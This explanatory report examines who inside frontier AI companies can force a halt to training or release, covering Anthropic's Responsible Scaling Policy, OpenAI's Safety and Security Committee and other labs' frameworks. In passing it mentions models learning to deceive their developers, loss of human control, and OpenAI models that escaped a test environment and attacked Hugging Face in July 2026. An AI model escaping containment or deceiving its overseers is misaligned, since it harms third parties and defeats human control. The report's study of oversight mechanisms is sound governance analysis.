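# Who inside an AI company can be required to stop a training run or a release

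## What a halt is and who can order one

A halt is a temporary or permanent stop to a training run, an internal use or a release that would otherwise go ahead. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They make a model in a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of chips for months, and then deploy it to their own staff or to customers.

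Executives can order a halt whenever they like, just as they can delay any other product. It is much less clear whether a rule can require someone inside the company to order one against the executives' wishes. Such a rule might name an officer with a duty to act, require a report to the board, give a committee a vote, or tie the halt to a test result. Its effect also depends on which activities it covers, because a developer runs several at once.

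### Where a stop can fall

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other data. This produces a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and can restart from any of them. Later training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well.

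A company can stop before pretraining starts. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wanted the time to secure the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. A stop this early leaves existing models in service and other research going. There is no new model yet for anyone to steal or misuse, but there is also none to test, so the case for stopping has to rest on forecasts and on the state of the company's defences.

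Stopping a training run at a checkpoint wastes little work, since the run can resume from the saved file. Engineers can test the saved model in the meantime. But the file can still be stolen, which would give the thief the model as it was when training stopped. The company's other training runs continue unless somebody stops them too.

During reinforcement learning, the training itself can do damage because the model may be running code and using tools while it learns. Stopping at this stage ends that activity but leaves the pretrained model, earlier checkpoints and any copies already in use elsewhere in the company. Developers sometimes interrupt training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

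The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's staff and systems start to use the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a separate category for "high-risk" internal uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Blocking those uses keeps the model away from sensitive work but does not stop training, so the model can keep getting more capable while approval is pending.

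Outsiders notice halts on release. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public on 30 September 2026 but still gave limited access to it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A halt on release protects the public from misuse by ordinary customers, but selected outsiders may still have the model, staff may use it every day, and the company may be using it to help train its successor.

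After release, a company can withdraw a model by cutting off access. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy said that if the company could not put the required safeguards in place, it would replace the model with a less capable one, and that in the case of a security failure it would delete the weights. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes the text in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Unless the developer deletes the weights, it still has a working model after withdrawal. If it has published the weights for anyone to download, withdrawal does not remove the copies on other people's machines.

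### From a duty to report to an automatic stop

People with a formal role in these decisions hold very different amounts of power. Some have only a duty to report. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer can keep using the model throughout. A report may lead someone else to act, but only if the recipient reads it in time and has the power to act.

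A right to recommend goes further. Under the OpenAI framework in force when METR compared companies' policies in December 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, could find a model's safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or a narrower release. The chief executive or a delegate then made the final decision and could accept any remaining risk.

A veto means the work cannot go ahead until the holder agrees. Google DeepMind's framework allows external deployment of a model that has reached one of its risk thresholds only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not specify who makes up that function or whether they answer to the executives who want the release. Its governance section is a single paragraph, which the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin.

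The last kind of halt follows automatically from a trigger. Magic, a company that builds coding models, adopted a rule that applied if one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming ability, at the end of a training run. Magic then had to have a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities ready, or halt further development until it did. The numerical threshold leaves little to dispute, but discretion shifts to the people who run the benchmark and decide whether the dangerous-capability tests are adequate.

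An officer's formal power to stop a release can also be weaker in practice when the chief executive wants the product out. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, deployment of a frontier model needs the approval of the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, who works for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In August 2026 Wang and the head of AI product met Zuckerberg about Muse, an AI agent whose release Meta had delayed over safety concerns. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent* cites three people with knowledge of the meeting who said Zuckerberg called Muse ready despite the risks. Meta released it on 8 September. A Meta spokesperson disputed that pressure from a rival start-up was behind the decision and pointed out that the company had held Muse back for several months. The release probably did not breach the framework, because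 the known problems, such as the agent changing a user's password without permission, fall well short of the catastrophes the framework covers.

### What gives a rule its force

Most of the rules so far come from safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. A company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, so the people the rules are meant to restrain are usually the people who can change them. Google DeepMind's framework has gone through four editions in 23 months, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), and the company expects the current one to "evolve substantially". Anthropic gave up an earlier commitment to pause by revising its policy. Frameworks still have some value, because staff, customers and journalists can compare what a company does with what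 it published, and a company that weakens its policy has to do so in public.

A corporation's charter, its founding legal document, is harder to change. In the United States, amending it normally takes both a board resolution and a shareholder vote. A charter can create a body with powers that the chief executive cannot remove alone, but it offers less protection where the same few people control the board and most of the shareholder votes.

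A developer may promise a customer, an investor or a state attorney general, in a contract or settlement, that it will follow a certain procedure. It then needs that party's consent to drop the procedure, and the court's consent too if a court has made the settlement's terms an order. The other party can agree to relax the terms or never enforce them.

Only a legislature can change a statute, although regulators may fill in the detail and courts decide what the words mean. A statute can also make company policy binding. Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty for as long as the promise stays in place. The company still largely chooses what to write in the framework about halting.

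### What the published frameworks say about halting

METR's December 2025 comparison covers the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA had them for development only, and Cohere had neither. In METR's March 2025 edition, the totals were eight for deployment and seven for development; xAI and NVIDIA account for the difference.

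A deployment halt guards against what users might do with a model, while a development halt matters when someone might steal the weights or when the danger arises in training itself, for instance if a model learns to deceive its developers about its aims. Under G42's framework, the company must restrict deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary safeguards against misuse, and must pause work on the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security.

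METR counts strong and weak language alike in its totals. Microsoft committed to pausing both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA was counted for referring to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though it did not explain when that would be. xAI set numerical thresholds for deployment, including that a system should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry test.

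The totals also predate the 2026 revisions to Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 on 17 April, and Rijo found that it was still the newest edition in late September. It sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model reaches a misuse level, the company must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, but this is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that can speed up or automate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, but not further development.

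A security requirement does apply to further development. Google DeepMind must have protected the model's weights to the recommended level or "otherwise assess" that the protection is adequate. One permitted ground for that assessment is that the model's security matches that of other models with similar capability. Read strictly, the requirement would bar further training of a model that failed it, but the framework does not state that consequence or explicitly commit the company to pausing a training run.

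Meta's earlier framework, as METR quoted it, attached the words "Stop development" to the critical risk threshold, the highest of three. Version 2, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced on 8 April, replaces them with "Develop with Mitigations" and lets development proceed "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". This replaces an instruction to stop with a condition for continuing. It still implies a halt if the risks are not acceptable, but Meta's own officers judge whether they are. Version 2 is also broader in that a model can now hit the critical threshold because of what might happen during its development, and the framework now covers loss of human control.

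Meta applied the new thresholds that autumn. It could not rule out that its Muse Wonder model would reach the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). With safeguards in place, Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model. The old framework would probably have led to the same result, because although it labelled the high threshold "Do not release", it also prescribed safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate. In both versions, a model that reaches the threshold first gets more safeguards, and a halt follows only if Meta itself judges them inadequate.

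### Seven questions for any halt

Councils, banks, hospitals and nuclear reactors also have rules for stopping work, some much older than any AI company. Those rules can be compared with the ones for AI using seven questions.

1. Who decides? It may be a named officer, a committee, a regulator, or nobody, if a measurement settles the matter.
2. On what trigger? A score on a test is hard to dispute, while "unacceptable risk" needs somebody to make a judgement and defend it.
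3. What stops? A ban on release can leave training and internal use untouched.
4. For how long? Some halts end on a date, as Anthropic's delay was meant to, and others last until a condition is met.
5. Who can override the decision, and does that person have to give reasons or put a name to it?
6. What allows a restart? Somebody has to show that the problem is gone, and it matters whether the people who want to resume are also the ones who judge the proof.
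7. What happens to those who disobey? Google DeepMind's framework names no penalty for releasing a model without the approval it requires. A statute can attach fines, disqualification or prison to the same act.

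## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the pause commitment it gave up

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has replaced it eight times since. The first version had two of the things needed for an internal halt: a promise to stop in stated circumstances, and a named officer to see that the company kept it. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, and nine months later it voluntarily delayed a training run.

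### How the original promise worked

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards, which were stricter for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition to include the promise, described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without sufficient safeguards.

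Under version 2.2, staff first checked quickly whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to have had a full assessment. A new assessment was required after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Staff then tested the model against capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

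If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. For the weapons threshold, that meant applying ASL-3 safeguards, which consisted of defences that held up against persistent attempts at misuse and security that protected the weights from non-state attackers. If those were not ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means in the meantime. If it could not, it had to restrict deployment and further training. A halt was the last resort, and the company could avoid it by having the safeguards ready in time.

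Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and went on releasing models. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, which is some evidence that the threat of a halt changed what people inside the company worked on. But Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May, removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop; the policy had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Whatever the motive, it made the requirement easier to meet shortly before the company had to meet it.

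Anthropic had already loosened the policy once after failing to comply fully with it. Anthropic (2026) reports in its online change log that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal, and in version 2.0 it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

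Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, although version 2.2 of its policy already tied thresholds to them. A model that could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. Anthropic also had to specify the safeguards before it trained or deployed such a model. The policy required the company to wait if nobody knew how to build that protection.

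### The officer's part in a decision

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held it first, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Version 2.2 of the policy gave the officer a role in each step between testing a model and releasing it.

The officer's clearest power to act alone was to order a comprehensive assessment of a model even when neither of the usual triggers applied. After the tests, staff sent a report to the chief executive and the officer, who decided together whether the model was safely below the thresholds. They also decided together whether the safeguards were good enough. If they chose to deploy after a capability assessment, they had to give the decision and the reports behind it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust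 before going ahead, but they did not need either body to agree.

The officer had at best an implied veto over a release that the chief executive wanted, and there is no public record of anyone using it. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, so on a strict reading the company could not proceed without the officer's agreement. But version 2.2 of the policy had no rule for a disagreement between the two. It did not send the dispute to the board or require the company to withhold the model until they settled it. The officer also interpreted the policy, and could use that authority to avoid a restriction as easily as to enforce one.

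Version 2.2 did not give the officer a fixed term, a removal procedure or protection against dismissal for refusing an approval. The company designated a member of staff as the officer, so its leadership could designate someone else. A co-founder is harder to replace than an ordinary compliance manager, but also tends to own a large stake in the company and so stands to lose money from a long halt.

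Employees could report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, or to a member of the board if the report concerned the officer's conduct. The officer had to investigate reports, tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk, and keep it informed of the general pattern. In March 2026 Anthropic published updated rules on these reports, with more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The usefulness of these channels depends on what the policy requires. Until February 2026, an employee who saw a training run going ahead without adequate safeguards could have reported it as a breach of Anthropic's promise to pause, but the company then dropped that promise.

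The chief executive and the officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board had to approve them after consultation with the Trust. The officer therefore helped write the rules as well as enforce them.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is the body most independent of Anthropic's management. Anthropic set it up with five trustees who had no financial interest in the company, and gave it the right to elect a growing share of the directors, reaching a majority within four years. Because directors can replace a chief executive, the Trust could indirectly bring about a halt. This would be slow, and would depend on the directors agreeing with the trustees about a particular model.

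Under version 3.2 of the policy, effective 29 April 2026, the Trust can now request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, approves the company's choice of reviewers, and must receive regular briefings. Trustees can therefore learn about a danger without relying only on the executives' account, but they can't use these powers to stop a training run or a release.

In August 2026 the Trust also lost a member to the company it oversees. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee since January, resigned to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. The Trust had four members at the time and planned to find a successor. The rule against financial interests does little if a trustee can move straight into a senior job at Anthropic, though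 nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company while he was a trustee.

### What version 3.0 put in place of the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding set it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the second set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

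Anthropic now relies on two kinds of publication for much of what the required safeguards used to do. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe how dangerous the company believes its models are and where its protections fall short of what it recommends to the industry. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

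Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

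The second reason was that Anthropic had hoped crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might not be able to reach the higher levels alone. The announcement cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply with it easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

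The argument from ambiguity is weaker than it looks, because the old policy already required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous when in doubt, and the company writes that it did so. Ambiguity made it harder to persuade outsiders, but it did not prevent Anthropic from keeping its own promise. The third reason is the strongest. If the necessary security is unattainable, the old rule would require Anthropic to halt for a long time while its competitors continue. Whether that would make the world safer depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than its competitors, and on whether a halt would persuade governments or other developers to follow.

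Critics thought Anthropic dropped its promise shortly before it became hard to keep. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the change among his complaints about Anthropic's conduct, describing it as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied publicly with a list of choices that had required sacrifices from the company, including supporting California's Senate Bill 53, filtering biological content aggressively and delaying a model called Mythos. The blogger thezvi, who reproduces Calvin's list and part of Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the sacrifices were real but argues that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

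Amodei's examples show that Anthropic sometimes chooses to hold back, but they don't settle Calvin's complaint, which was about whether the company could be forced to.

Anthropic's own language gave people reason to rely on the promise. It had used the words "public commitment", and in the February announcement it recalled hoping that the policy would make safeguards a requirement for training and launching models. The chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for one responsible practice or another. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a living document. The revisions it had published from 2024 onwards partly support that answer, but they had adjusted the tests and the safeguards, whereas this revision removed the duty to stop.

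### The versions since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times in 2026. The table gives the changes that bear most on halting.

| Version | Effective | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards lag; officer's post created |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability thresholds tied to required safeguards; longer interval between tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating junior research and for dramatic acceleration |
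| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider covered by ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Roadmap and Risk Reports in place of the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of acceleration; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New review powers and briefings for the Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; revised approach to updates between Risk Reports |
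| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Same main sections as version 3.0 |

Anthropic issued version 3.1 partly because readers had found the wording of 3.0 unclear. It states that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the newest edition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the changes since the previous report, including new definitions of two thresholds and new rules on what the company may redact.

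### A threshold crossed without a halt

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds, which concerns the automation of AI research. A company meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two used to. In the second case, AI must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

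Anthropic disclosed the news in filings for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met it, basing the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the second filing, the company had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

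Outside evaluators had already doubted the earlier assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the Risk Report implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the result depends on who makes it, and Anthropic did not publish some of its forecasts. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's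 work harder to check, but wrote that the details could help other developers go faster.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy's plan for this stage is the central records and AI monitoring described in the Roadmap, ambitious security research, systematic alignment checks, and better internal testing of safeguards. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

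The nearest equivalent in version 2.2 was the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which required security against state attackers and probably a written case that the model's risks were acceptable. If version 2.2 had still been in force, Anthropic would have had to meet those conditions before training or deploying a model that crossed the threshold. It might have argued that no existing model had done so, but this would have been much harder to argue for the next model, because the November finding was based on what the company expected from future models.

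### The three halts of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced three restraints. The longest delays the next model's pretraining to January, and the company is shifting staff to safety work in the meantime. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

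January is a target, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic has not published a test that it must pass before pretraining starts, so the company itself decides whether its progress is sufficient.

The second is the pause on general release, which will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. It does not affect models already on sale. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement and ten days before its shares began trading.

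The third is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Its effect depends on how the company classifies research, since much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful.

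Amodei announced all three decisions, and Eadicicco and WPXI attribute them to him and the company. Neither account mentions a decision by the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board vote or a request from the Trust, though the officer and the directors may well have taken part. The policy did not require the delay, and the dates suggest that the threshold finding did not trigger it either. According to Tech Trenches' personal blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic disclosed in its first public filing, on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The post takes this to be the same delay. Anthropic made that filing two weeks before it reported meeting the threshold.

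Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The author still believes that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law gives the claim some credibility, but it only requires Anthropic to describe its plans truthfully and does not prevent the company from changing them.

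Amodei does not regard any of this as a pause in AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which is the closest thing left to the old promise. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out that it was wrong, or why it would then stop. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had at least tried to answer the first question by fixing tests and thresholds in advance.

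### How much time the delay buys

Amodei described six weeks as substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and adds that it is probably slightly too low.

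The group simulates how AI speeds up AI research and estimates how far a given restraint delays later milestones, including an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The results vary widely, and the published figures are medians. The estimated delay is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms and existing models while pretraining waits, so a run that starts six weeks late may leave the company less than six weeks behind.

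In the same modelling, the 14-day wait has a larger effect, although it sounds like the smaller concession. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the first milestone would come about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. The wait recurs with each new model and keeps the best model out of the research that produces its successor. Amodei wants legislation to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

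These estimates depend on a speculative model of events that have not happened, and they measure only time. Six weeks of security work could make the weights harder to steal even if the next model arrives almost on schedule.

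## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can hold back a model even if the chief executive wants to release it. OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general in writing that the committee will keep this power, so the company can't remove it just by revising a policy. By contrast, Anthropic's leaders chose the delays of November 2026 and can end them when they like.

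### How the committee got its power

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024. Four directors led it: chairman Bret Taylor, chief executive Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior technical staff joined them. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to recommend limits on his own decisions. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Earlier that month, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike had left the company, and Leike had accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

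That summer Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee. In September he became chair of a reorganised committee that no longer included Altman or Taylor. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the new committee as independent and gave it authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether it could act alone. The board could also withdraw the committee's authority.

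This became harder a year later, because OpenAI needed two states not to oppose its restructuring. OpenAI was a nonprofit that ran its business through a subsidiary, and it wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money. State attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

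OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, KPBS (2025) reported. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for commitments that included the Safety and Security Committee's powers.

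### What the committee may require

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system. The committee can do this even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, so executives cannot defeat an objection by showing that the model passed its tests. Jennings secured the same power in nearly the same words.

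Under the memorandum, the committee is also to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, meaning a veto. A contract between the Foundation and the company was to set out the details, and OpenAI had to give a copy to Bonta. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority. The memorandum does not specify how many members must agree before the committee can stop a release.

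It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. The halting clause covers only releases, and the strongest measure it names, after "up to and including", is halting one. The approval right gives the committee a stronger argument for a power over training. It applies to the safety practices that the committee oversees, which the memorandum defines as covering "model development and deployment". Development includes training, so the committee could argue that the company needs its approval before a dangerous run goes ahead. OpenAI could answer that the memorandum ties the right to "current practice" before the restructuring, and that the practice it had described publicly concerned launches.

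OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews safeguards, "may" review the company's determinations at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee those determinations. The committee can therefore examine decisions about training, but the wording doesn't require the company to ask it first. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Power over releases alone could not have stopped those tests, because some of the models had not been released.

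The committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company's board cannot abolish it or choose its members. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees.

### The duty to consider only the mission

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Directors of such a company normally balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Under the agreements, however, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to the committee's members.

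If a three-month delay would cost OpenAI a billion dollars, a director could not count that loss as a reason to release the model. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics who had opposed the original plan, calls the duty to disregard such losses the most important improvement in the final deal.

However, a director who wants to release a model can still argue that doing so serves the mission. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as having written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". A director who agreed could sincerely believe that a long delay would harm humanity. Another might argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. An attorney general would probably need board minutes,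 private messages or testimony to show that money was the real reason.

The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues" either. If directors treat a decision as an ordinary commercial matter, they can consider profit. A later assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026), asked OpenAI to explain how it distinguishes safety and security issues from commercial ones, and whether the committee had any say in the company's contract with the Pentagon.

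### Two formal requests for delay

In an interview a few days after the agreements, Kolter said they largely confirmed authority the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether the committee had ever used that ability, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

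Kolter gave a fuller answer in May 2026, when he testified in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

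The public record contains nothing comparable for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. The committee may have made the two requests before the October 2025 agreements, when the board could still have changed the committee's rules. It may have found a danger that OpenAI's staff had missed, or formally asked for time that the staff already wanted.

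It is also unclear why executives have not pushed back. They may respect the committee's judgement, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to them. There is no public case in which the committee refused a release and the chief executive resisted. Informal delays may be more useful from day to day than a formal refusal, since the committee can hold up a model while it waits for an answer, without declaring the model unsafe.

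### Shared directors and missing staff

Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026. Its five signatories work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, and consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. They still rated OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases, because of Kolter's testimony. Their main doubts were about the committee's independence and resources.

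The Foundation had ten directors at the time, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board, including the three who had joined him on the committee in 2024. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, a committee member, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.

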